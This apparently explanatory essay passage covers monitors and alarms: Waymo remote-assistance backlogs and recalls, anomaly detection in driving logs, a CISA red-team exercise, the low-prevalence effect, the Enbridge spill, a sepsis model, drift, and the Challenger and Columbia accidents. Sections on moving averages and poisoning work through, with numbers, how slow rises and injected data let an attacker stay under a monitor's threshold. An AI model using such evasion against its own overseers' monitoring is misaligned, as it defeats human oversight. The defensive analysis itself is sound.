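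Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. This had worked in smaller outages, but now so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. The delays added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

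This can happen quickly. Suppose that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a blackout raises the number received to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another half an hour for an answer. The delay occurs because so many requests arrive together, even though each one is routine.

The rule of three doesn't account for this, because it treats events as independent. Thousands of trouble-free crossings at dark traffic lights on separate days would be almost no evidence of how a fleet would handle them all on the same afternoon. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross with fewer confirmations. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the checks that Waymo had added as a precaution.

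In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) argues that developers can't train cars on every edge case and will need remote assistants for the rest. He also uses the Austin bus case to show that an assistant can cause an incident. Assistants therefore have to be accurate, and a company needs enough of them for its worst day, when requests are most correlated.

### Floods and roadworks

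Two more recalls followed in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and drove on. Slowing down was not an adequate response to the danger. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, until it had a permanent fix, restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

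The other recall, of 3,871 vehicles in July, concerned roadworks on freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In some cases the software didn't recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

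These recalls show two different failures. A better detector would help when the software doesn't recognise a construction zone, but not when it has already detected a flood. The seven cars in one day also show that faults in a fleet can cluster. Unlike human drivers, thousands of cars with the same software may all make the same mistake.

The three Waymo recalls each concerned a different behaviour, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next one will concern a new behaviour is 100%. Three events are far too few for a useful estimate, and companies don't recall vehicles for every unexpected behaviour, but nothing in the recalls so far suggests that new behaviours are running out.

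### Searching driving logs for rare scenes

Developers can find unusual events without waiting for a crash or a citation. Their cars record far more driving than people could watch, so they use anomaly detectors to select scenes for review. In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) tested one such method on 100 hours of driving on European public roads.

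They cut the recordings into overlapping windows of six seconds and summarised each in a few features. These were the change in speed, heavy rain, strong sun, a blurred camera image, the state of the road surface, lane keeping and the risk of hitting a nearby vehicle. The change in speed was relative:

relative speed range = (highest speed − lowest speed) / highest speed

Le and colleagues measure braking as the drop in speed divided by the initial speed. Braking from 30 to 10 km/h gives 0.67, while braking from 200 to 180 km/h gives 0.1. They chose this measure because the second kind of braking is more common and less likely to be abnormal. But a routine stop at a red light gives 1, the highest possible value, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean hard braking.

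The detector, called *Deep Isolation Forest*, first passes the features through 50 neural networks with random, untrained weights. Each network rearranges the data differently, which can separate unusual combinations of features that are hard to isolate in the original data. The program then applies an isolation method to each version, using samples of 256 windows. If h is the average number of random cuts needed to isolate a window over all 300 sets of cuts, its anomaly score is

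score = 2^(−h/c)

where c is the number of cuts expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 here. A window that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only 5 scores 0.71.

The recordings were unlabelled, so Le and colleagues wrote rules for what should count as an anomaly, such as poor lane keeping in heavy rain, a high risk of collision, or heavy rain on a dry road. The rules selected 550 windows, about 2% of the data.

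| Windows examined | Matched the rules | Did not match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 highest scores, Deep Isolation Forest | 84 | 16 |
| 100 highest scores, ordinary isolation forest | 65 | 35 |
| 100 chosen at random | 12 | 88 |

The paper describes the first result as detecting 84% of the anomalies, but 84% is the precision among the top 100 windows. Recall at that cut-off was 84 of 550, or 15%, and no method that selected only 100 windows could have exceeded 18%. The 12 matches in the random sample are also puzzling. If the rules match 2% of the data, 100 random windows should contain about two matches, and 12 would be extremely unlikely by chance.

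A more basic problem is that the rules and the detector use the same features. The rules select extreme values and odd combinations, which an isolation method is designed to find, so some agreement is inevitable. Heavy rain on a dry road, for example, is more likely to be a sensor error than a hazard. The 16 windows that matched no rule could be false alarms or hazards that the rules missed.

Le and colleagues also looked at video from the highest-scoring windows and found some dangerous scenes, including high speed on a slippery road and sudden braking after another driver changed lanes without signalling. The method can therefore find hazards, but the share it finds is unknown because nobody reviewed the low-scoring windows.

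Some hazards would be nearly invisible to the search. The collision feature covers only vehicles, so a pedestrian standing in the road on a dry evening would not show up in the record unless the car braked or swerved. The scene before the Cruise crash could look ordinary in the same way. To estimate how many hazards the search misses, a developer would have to review a random sample of low-scoring windows and compare the scores with crashes and near misses.

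## How people come to dismiss true alarms

In the Austin school bus case, the car's software referred the decision to a person, who got it wrong. Most monitors also leave the final decision to people, who may dismiss a true alarm because they expect it to be false, are tired, or have no time to check it. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Two security teams

On 25 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory called *A Tale of Two SOCs*. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's computers for intruders. CISA had run simulated attacks on two unnamed organisations at the same time, using similar methods. Organization A provides government services and Organization B is a water utility.

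At Organization B, three employees clicked on links in deceptive emails. The SOC isolated their computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, as Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports. At Organization A, the testers reached sensitive business systems without anyone responding. The security software there had raised alarms, but according to CISA, thousands of false positives "obscured the alerts triggered by red team activity". (A red team is a group of testers who play the attacker.)

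Staff at Organization A looked at one true alarm, about a server used to manage other computers. They couldn't work out who owned the server and closed the alarm as a false positive, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Unlike confirming a routine change, failing to find the owner was not evidence against an attack.

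Severity labels don't explain why the two teams acted differently. At Organization A, the testers' activity raised low- and medium-severity alarms, while many of the false alarms ranked higher. But the staff at Organization B investigated their three alarms, which also had only a medium rating, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

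CISA attributes much of the difference to tuning, which means adjusting alarms so that normal business activity doesn't set them off. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary for the water industry, also credits the utility's knowledge of its normal activity and its defenders' authority to act quickly.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from false alarms. Organization A had several SOCs that used different tools and couldn't see one another's alarms. According to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, its analysts had limited authority and no written procedure for passing a problem on, so they tended to wait when they were unsure. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, also lists organisational silos and technology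 sprawl as obstacles. The testers also didn't get into both organisations in the same way. With only two organisations and this many differences, nobody can tell which difference mattered most. A security vendor's strategist told IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* that the gap had nothing to do with tools, which is hard to reconcile with the separate tools at Organization A.

Organization B also succeeded only partly. After it shut the testers out, its IT staff gave them access to a computer so the exercise could continue. From there, the testers gained full control of the network and reached the organisation's cloud accounts. The SOC caught them again at a machine bordering the industrial control network and isolated that machine. Both organisations ended up compromised, and the quick response to the first alarms had stopped only one route in.

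### Rare targets are easier to miss

Experiments can separate the effect of rarity from the effects of tools and procedures. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers did an artificial version of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, although the targets were no harder to see. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

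Signal detection theory describes such errors with two quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell targets from harmless images. The *criterion*, like a monitor's threshold, is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, that earlier studies have consistently found a change in the criterion but little change in sensitivity.

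A simple model shows how large a change would be needed. Suppose each image's evidence score follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for harmless images and 3 for targets. If half of the images contain a target, a criterion of 1.5 produces the fewest errors and misses 7% of targets. Raising the criterion to 2.5 increases the misses to 31%. The table applies three criteria to 10,000 images with 100 targets.

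| Criterion | Targets missed | False alarms | Total errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 661 | 668 | 12% |
| 2.5 | 31 | 61 | 92 | 53% |
| 3.03 | 51 | 12 | 63 | 80% |

The last row has the fewest errors possible at this prevalence, although it misses half of the targets. If only the number of errors matters, the searcher at 2.5 is still too willing to report a target. By Elkan's rule, 2.5 is the best criterion if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm, and 1.5 is the best if a miss is 99 times as bad. Raising the criterion for rare targets is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the total number of errors, but it becomes a serious fault when the target is a bomb or a tumour.

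The model is only an illustration, because real searchers also decide how long to look. Caruso and colleagues describe a *dual threshold* account, in which a person has one threshold for calling an item a target and another for giving up the search. When targets are rare, people give up sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, most of the misses come from incomplete searches, in which the person never inspected the target. Eye-tracking studies of radiologists found the same in more than a third of missed cancers. Lowering the threshold for calling an item a target can't prevent these misses.

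### Professionals and very rare items

The effect also appeared in radiologists, who have more reason to care about missing a cancer than laboratory volunteers have to care about missing an imaginary weapon. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists in a breast screening service at a city hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

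This is the most convincing evidence that the effect exists outside the laboratory, because the images were the same in both settings. Other differences between the settings could still account for some of the gap. Clinical work brings interruptions and other duties, and a radiologist in a special session knows she is being tested.

The effect also seems to get stronger as targets get rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff points out that about 1 in 100 mammograms may show cancer, while any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. So a screener may be well prepared for cancer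 in general and still miss an unusual form of it. Game players are not professional screeners, though, and the rarest items may have been harder to recognise simply because players had seldom seen them.

Not every study finds that lowered expectation is the main cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes some of the effect to habit, because people who press the "nothing there" button hundreds of times start to press it too soon. They can often catch this mistake if the program lets them correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If this is right, some misses that seem to result from a stricter criterion are due to inattention. But 10% is far above the prevalence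 of cancers in screening, so the result may not hold there.

### Attempts to reduce the effect

The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes to the task that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together, forcing slower answers and mixing in more common targets. Only one worked. Between long stretches of trials with few targets and no feedback, the researchers inserted short bursts with many targets and feedback after each answer. People found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as they would if their criterion moved from 2.5 back towards 1.5 in the table.

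Feedback matters because it teaches people how rare the targets are. A person who hears "correct" after 99 out of 100 "nothing there" answers learns to expect no target. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on spotting road hazards and diseased blood cells in which low prevalence made people more reluctant to report a target, but only when they received feedback. The experts in the blood-cell study behaved like the novices. Without feedback, people who sort ambiguous items one at a time can do the opposite and start to count borderline cases as targets.

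Misleading feedback can exploit this. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which summaries that exaggerated the number of misses made people report cancer too readily. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also supports false feedback as a remedy. However, it would cause more false alarms, and an employer who lied to staff about their errors would probably lose their trust once they found out.

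Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately under an unequal reward scheme than an equal one, although prevalence influenced them more than reward did. Showing people where they had already looked didn't improve their search. The evidence on inserting test images with known targets is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) presents them as a way to reduce the low-prevalence effect, whereas *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them was no more sensitive than screening each image twice.

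### Responding to unreliable alarms

Unlike baggage screeners, who search for targets themselves, security analysts and nurses usually wait for an alarm and then decide whether to believe it. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had students work on a demanding task while alarms sounded in the background. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true, a pattern called *probability matching*. The others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

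Matching sounds like a sensible compromise, but it is usually a poor one. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true, that checking an alarm costs 1 and that ignoring a true one costs 10. If nothing distinguishes the true alarms from the false ones, the costs are:

| Policy | Alarms checked | True alarms missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Check 25 at random | 25 | 18.75 | 212.50 |
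| Check none | 0 | 25 | 250 |

The cost of checking some alarms at random always lies between the cost of checking all of them and the cost of checking none, so one of those two policies is at least as good. If ignoring a true alarm cost only 2, checking none would be best. Checking only some alarms makes sense if people can pick out the likelier ones, for example because two instruments agree, or if they don't have time for all of them. In both cases, the number they check should depend on costs and capacity instead of matching the share of alarms that are true.

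### Expectation, fatigue and lack of time

People often use *alarm fatigue*, or "alert fatigue" in computer security, to mean any failure to respond after many false alarms. IT Pro applies the term to Organization A. But CISA's findings, as reported, don't show that the analysts there were tired. A well-rested analyst who knew that nearly all the alarms were false, or who had 2,000 more to read, might also have ignored them.

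These causes leave different traces:

| Cause | How it would show | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered expectation | Misses occur even early in a shift with plenty of time, and fall when true events become more common | More precise alarms, rewards that reflect the cost of a miss, practice with frequent true cases |
| Fatigue or wandering attention | Misses increase with time on the task and fall after a break | Shorter spells of work, rotation, more varied tasks |
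| Lack of time | Alarms stay unread, or checks get shorter as the queue grows | Fewer alarms, more staff, a better order of work |

An employer who misidentifies why people dismiss true alarms can waste a lot of money on the wrong remedy. Hiring more analysts shortens the queue but doesn't change how likely each analyst thinks an alarm is to be real, and in Wolfe's experiments neither working with a partner nor answering more slowly solved the problem. A break can refresh a tired radiologist, but cancer will be just as rare in the images she returns to. Rewards for finding intruders won't help much if an analyst has ten seconds per alarm.

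The causes can also add to one another. False alarms make people less likely to believe the next one, take up their time and tire them. Making the alarms more precise would address all of these effects, which is a good reason to begin there, but it may reduce recall if engineers only raise the threshold.

Organization A's analysts also lacked the authority to isolate a computer, so they couldn't contain an intrusion even if they believed the alarm, were alert and had time to respond.

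### The Enbridge oil spill

Staff who have the authority to act can still misread an alarm, as happened in one of the largest inland oil spills in US history. At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke open in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms went off in the control centre in Edmonton, Alberta, but the staff didn't recognise the leak for more than 17 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the accident in a 2012 report.

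The pipeline broke during the last stages of a planned shutdown, when the staff expected pressures to change. The leak detection program compared the amount of oil entering the line with the amount leaving and raised an alarm when the two didn't match. A leak causes such a mismatch, but so does *column separation*. If the pressure in part of a pipeline drops too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the column of liquid. Oil pumped in then fills the gap before any comes out at the other end.

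The staff settled on column separation as the explanation. They restarted the line at about 4 a.m. and pumped for around an hour, then tried again after 7 a.m. for about half an hour. Most of the oil they pumped ran out through the break, and the two restarts accounted for 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons that escaped. A worker from a local gas company finally reported the oil to the control centre at 11:17 a.m.

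Column separation was a reasonable first explanation, but if it was correct, the gap should have filled as pumping continued. Suppose that 99 out of 100 such alarms come from a gap and one from a leak, and that 95% of gaps close within ten minutes of pumping. After ten minutes, about five gaps and one leak would remain, so the probability of a leak would rise from 1% to 17%. If another ten minutes closed 95% of the remaining gaps, it would reach 80%. These figures are invented, and a very large gap could take much longer to fill, but the staff should have become more suspicious of a leak as they kept pumping without result. Instead, they concluded that the gap must be large and needed more oil.

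Enbridge required control centre staff to shut the line down if they couldn't resolve a column separation within ten minutes. The NTSB found that staff had grown used to departing from procedures, and that they gave more weight to a specialist's mistaken reading of the leak alarms than to direct signs of a leak, such as zero pressure.

They also took the lack of outside reports as evidence that the pipeline was intact. A lack of reports is evidence against a leak only if somebody would have noticed the oil and known whom to call. Residents had been calling the emergency services about a strong smell since the evening, but nobody connected the calls with the pipeline or told Edmonton.

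The NTSB attributed the accident only partly to operator error. The pipe broke because of corrosion and cracks that Enbridge had failed to deal with, and the agency blamed the long delay on inadequate training and wider company failures. Little in this account suggests that tiredness or too many alarms was the main cause. The staff discussed the alarms at length and kept returning to the same explanation, so more rest or a larger team might not have helped.

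### A sepsis alarm in a Michigan hospital

People sometimes have good reason to give an alarm little weight. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, whose software manages patient records in many US hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

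The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With the alarm threshold set at a score of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model flagged 18% of stays, yet caught only 33% of sepsis cases. An alarm raised the probability of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, and the lack of an alarm lowered it to 5.4%. A doctor would therefore lose little information by paying little attention to the score, whether or not she was tired.

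Doctors had also spotted many of the 843 cases themselves. Wong and colleagues counted 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 alarms. If checking an alarm takes a minute and leads to earlier treatment, 38 minutes is worth spending for a chance to save a life. If each alarm starts a round of blood tests and unnecessary antibiotics, the burden is much greater. The figures come from one hospital system and would differ in another with different patients or a different alarm threshold.

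A 2024 follow-up from the same university examined whether the model was partly repeating doctors' own suspicions, since its inputs included things doctors do when they already suspect an infection. The AUC was about 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance for scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting it. An alarm can therefore count as a success in a test even if it sounds too late to help, after the doctor has already acted.

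Epic revised the model in 2022. The new version relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and Epic advises hospitals to train it on their own patients. These changes address weaknesses, but training on local data gives each hospital a somewhat different model, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of recall or precision at another.

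### When ignoring alarms is rational

Security analysts who dismiss alarms can justify it by citing even lower precision than the sepsis model's. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined 115.6 million alarms recorded over about four years at a research computing centre in Illinois. Analysts there faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day, about 0.01% of which were connected with a successful attack.

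If the SOC's nine members had done nothing but read alarms for eight hours a day, each would have had about 11 seconds per alarm on the quietest days and 2 seconds on the busiest. The centre has used a program since 2020 to deal with some of the alarms automatically, but nine people could not read the rest carefully, however motivated they were.

Reading them all would also be a bad use of money. The network alarms could have revealed only 7 of the period's 11 successful attacks, or one for every 16.5 million alarms. Even at $1 per alarm, checking them all would cost $16.5 million per detectable attack.

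The calculation is an exaggeration in one respect, because alarms come in groups. A single attack in November 2021 set off about 1,100 of them, nearly all about the same compromised server. An analyst who looked at one alarm per computer per day would have had far less to read and could still have found the attack. Ignoring most individual alarms is therefore reasonable, as long as someone looks at the groups. Yang and colleagues find that rare or abnormal patterns of alarms can help separate successful attacks from the rest.

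Most of the ignored alarms were correct detections. Yang and colleagues classify 49% as *benign triggers*, in which the detector correctly found what it was designed to find, but the organisation had a good reason for it. For example, a rule may flag a computer running an outdated version of Java that the organisation needs for an old system. At least another 27% were failed attacks.

Interviews with analysts support this. Yang and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which 18 SOC members complained about the volume of alarms but, surprisingly, were not worried about false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 20 SOC members in 2022 to find out why. Many of them thought that most so-called false positives were benign triggers. Analysts who hold this view see an alarm about the old Java program as correct but unimportant. They close it because they know their organisation, and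 a detector without that knowledge can't make the same judgement.

This is a good reason to close the alarm but not to forget about it, because the outdated program remains a weakness, and an attacker who exploits it may set off the same alarm that analysts have closed many times. Interviews record what analysts believe about their alarms, and a check of the closed alarms may show something different.

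The defence also does not cover every dismissal. Someone who closes a Java alarm knows which computer it concerns and why the program is there. The staff at Organization A knew neither the owner nor the purpose of the server, so they had no basis for calling its alarm benign. Finding the owner might have been slow in an organisation with several disconnected teams, but the staff could have left the alarm open until someone found out.

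## What happens when the definition of normal changes

An analyst who has closed the same alarm fifty times comes to think of it as normal. Many monitors also update the definition of normal they use, based on recent data. They need to because normal behaviour changes over time, which is known as *drift*. But these updates can also lead a monitor to classify a threat as normal.

### Why a fixed norm stops working

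The small firm in the first example recorded an average of 6 failed logins a day, with a standard deviation of 2, so a threshold of 3 raises an alarm above 12. Suppose the firm hires more staff and the average rises, while the norm and the day-to-day variation stay the same. If the counts follow a bell curve, false alarms increase quickly:

| Average failed logins a day | Harmless days that raise an alarm |
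|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 2% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 12 | 50% |

According to *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), changes in harmless network traffic often cause a sharp increase in false positives from intrusion detectors.

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) calls a change in how often familiar behaviours occur *data drift*, and a change in the behaviours themselves *concept drift*. Concept drift is harder to detect because the data may look the same as before. Suppose a contractor signs in every night from abroad, and after the contract ends, a thief keeps using the account at the same hours. The log looks the same, but the sign-ins are now a threat. Relearning the norm from recent data would account for more frequent sign-ins after the firm hired more staff, but it wouldn't reveal the thief.

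### How a slow rise escapes a moving average

A simple way to keep a norm up to date is an exponentially weighted average:

new norm = (1 − a) × old norm + a × new observation

The update weight a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.1, the newest observation makes up a tenth of the norm, and the influence of each older one shrinks by 10% per step.

Suppose the observation rises by r at every step. Each update closes a share a of the gap between observation and norm, and the next step adds r:

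next gap = (1 − a) × gap + r

The gap stops growing when a × gap equals r, so it settles at r/a. Without noise, a gap that starts at zero never exceeds r/a, so the monitor never raises an alarm if r is below a times the threshold, where the threshold is in the same units as the observation.

At the firm, the threshold is 6 failed logins above the norm. With a = 0.1, any rise slower than 0.6 a day goes unnoticed. Suppose an attacker increases his daily password guesses by one every two days, so r = 0.5 and the gap is about 5. After 100 days he is making 50 guesses a day, and the monitor has raised no alarm. With a fixed norm, it would have raised one within two weeks.

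A smaller update weight makes the attacker wait longer, but it also makes the monitor slower to adapt to harmless change. The last column of the table covers the case where the firm acquires another company and its daily count jumps permanently by 8.

| Update weight | Fastest rise without an alarm | Days to reach 50 guesses a day | False alarms after the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 a day | 17 | 1 |
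| 0.1 | 0.6 a day | 84 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 a day | 834 | 29 |

Leaving flagged days out of the update isn't a good solution either, because the norm would never adjust to the takeover and the alarms would continue indefinitely.

Random variation makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. With the usual standard deviation of 2, an attacker whose gap has settled at 5 would set off an alarm on about 31% of days. If he raises his daily count by only one guess every ten days, the gap is about 1 and alarms occur on about 0.7% of days, compared with 0.2% without him. He still reaches about 36 guesses a day within a year.

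Some detectors store several normal patterns instead of one average. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes one that treats a new pattern as normal only after it has recurred, so its first appearances get high anomaly scores. A short delay before reporting removes some of these false alarms but also slows the response to a real threat. Updates can also make a detector worse. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a paper on checking a new version before it replaces the old one, cites evidence from outside security that well-intentioned updates can do more harm than good.

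### Threats already in the training data

Harmless drift makes a norm out of date, but a norm can also be wrong from the start because its training data contains unnoticed threats. *IMPACT* (2026) tested this by adding anomalies to the training data at rates of 2% to 10%. Detectors that treated all unlabelled data as normal missed more anomalies of the same kind, and their performance fell as the rate rose.

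To reduce the damage, IMPACT's method estimates how each training example influences the model, then relabels the suspicious ones as anomalies. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) remove them instead in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. They train a network to reproduce its input, track how closely it copies each example early in training, and discard examples whose results fall in sparse regions. Like SoftPatch in the factory tests, this method risks discarding rare but harmless examples too.

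*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) describes a way to adjust a trained detector's scores without changing the detector, using evidence from another source such as a pretrained image model or expert knowledge. This suits a company that bought its detector and can't retrain it, but it helps only if the other source can identify threats that the detector learned to treat as normal.

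### Poisoning a norm on purpose

An attacker can also corrupt a norm deliberately, which is called *poisoning*. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a monitor for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The monitor used *principal component analysis* (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic across a network. Its anomaly score measured the traffic that these patterns didn't explain.

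The monitor learned a new norm every week, so an attacker could prepare for a flood by sending extra traffic along the chosen route for a week, mostly when it was already busy. This made traffic on the route more variable, so PCA treated large swings there as normal and was less likely to flag the flood.

The team had published early results in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using data from Abilene, an American research network. Without poisoning, the monitor missed 4% of attacks. After a week of poisoning that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, it missed 24%. In a slower version, called "boiling frog", the attacker raised traffic by 5% each week and had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks.

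The defence replaced PCA's measure of variation with one based on medians, which extreme values barely affect. At the firm, one unnoticed attack in the training data lowered the score of a day with 14 failures from 4 to 0.3. Using medians, the same day would score 5.4, because the median is 6 with or without the attack and the typical distance from it stays at about 1.5 on a comparable scale.

Rubinstein and colleagues report that this defence greatly reduced the effect of poisoning and lost little accuracy when there was none. With moderate poisoning, the original monitor performed close to chance.

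The evidence on slow poisoning is less complete. The real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the original monitor didn't work consistently from week to week, so the team tested the slow attack on simulated traffic with no long-term drift. The monitor's failure under such easy conditions is strong evidence against it. But the test can't show how well a defence would distinguish poisoning from harmless growth, which is the harder problem. Medians work when most of the data are clean, but if an attacker adds a little to every day's count, the median rises too.

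Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much effort poisoning takes. Their monitor uses the average of past observations as its norm and raises an alarm for anything beyond a fixed distance from it. The attacker repeatedly sends observations just inside that distance, in the direction of the planned attack.

Suppose the monitor gives each new observation a weight of 1/1,000. Each poisoned observation then moves the norm by a thousandth of the alarm distance, so moving it by five alarm distances takes 5,000 observations. If the monitor instead starts with 1,000 observations and weights all observations equally, each new one moves the norm less than the last, and the same shift takes about 1,000 × (e⁵ − 1), or 147,000 observations. However, such a monitor also becomes very slow to adjust to harmless change.

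Limiting the attacker's share of the data is more effective, because harmless observations keep pulling the norm back. If he supplies a share ν and the monitor accepts all harmless observations, the norm settles on average ν/(1 − ν) alarm distances from its starting point. With 5% of the data, he can move it only about 0.05 alarm distances, however long he continues. Kloft and Laskov's tests on real web traffic supported their bounds. But the result doesn't protect the firm that counts failed logins, because the attacker's guesses are part of every daily total.

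*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples needed to defeat three common anomaly detection methods. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examines neural networks that monitor industrial equipment and keep learning during use. The attacker in that study can falsify only readings that go to both the monitor and the equipment's controller, so attempts to mislead the monitor may also disturb the equipment.

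### The Challenger seals

Organisations can also change their definition of normal without anyone intending harm. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed.

Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier shuttle flights, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Each time, engineers studied the damage and made changes, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. People accept a small departure from a standard, nothing bad happens, and they then judge the next departure against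 the one they accepted.

A shuttle launch in January 1985, after three exceptionally cold nights, should have been a warning, because gas eroded the first O-ring and reached the second. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers realised that they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but this work had low priority, partly because such cold seemed unlikely to return. When it returned a year later, engineers warned against launching but had no test data to support their case.

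Vaughan concludes that the launch was a terrible mistake rather than misconduct. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she argues that the threat of punishment doesn't prevent such decisions, because the people making them consider their conduct normal.

Others have been less forgiving. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* mentions claims that senior managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that advising against the launch would hurt their bid for a new contract. Allan McDonald, the company's most senior representative at the launch site, said some staff at NASA and the company were untruthful after the disaster.

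These criticisms don't refute Vaughan's account of the earlier flights. A cover-up afterwards is weak evidence about what people believed beforehand, and a contract might explain one night's decision better than it explains years of accepting damage. But Vaughan's account doesn't rule out self-interest, because an accepted risk is easier to defend, including for someone who has other reasons to want a launch.

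### Foam strikes on Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing. A case study by NASA (2013) puts the foam's length at 21 to 27 inches and its speed relative to the shuttle at more than 400 mph. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

The space shuttle's original design rules did not allow its external tank to shed debris, and its heat shield was built to withstand only tiny impacts. Yet NASA had to replace more than 300 damaged heat-shield tiles after Columbia's first flight in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight, and that NASA gradually came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

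NASA called some foam losses "in-family", a term for problems it had previously experienced, analysed and understood. But the board found that NASA often relied on experience instead of analysis, and engineers never fully understood why the foam came off. The board compared this body of experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger departures from the design. A norm based on the worst damage the shuttle has survived can only widen, unlike a moving average, which can fall when the data do.

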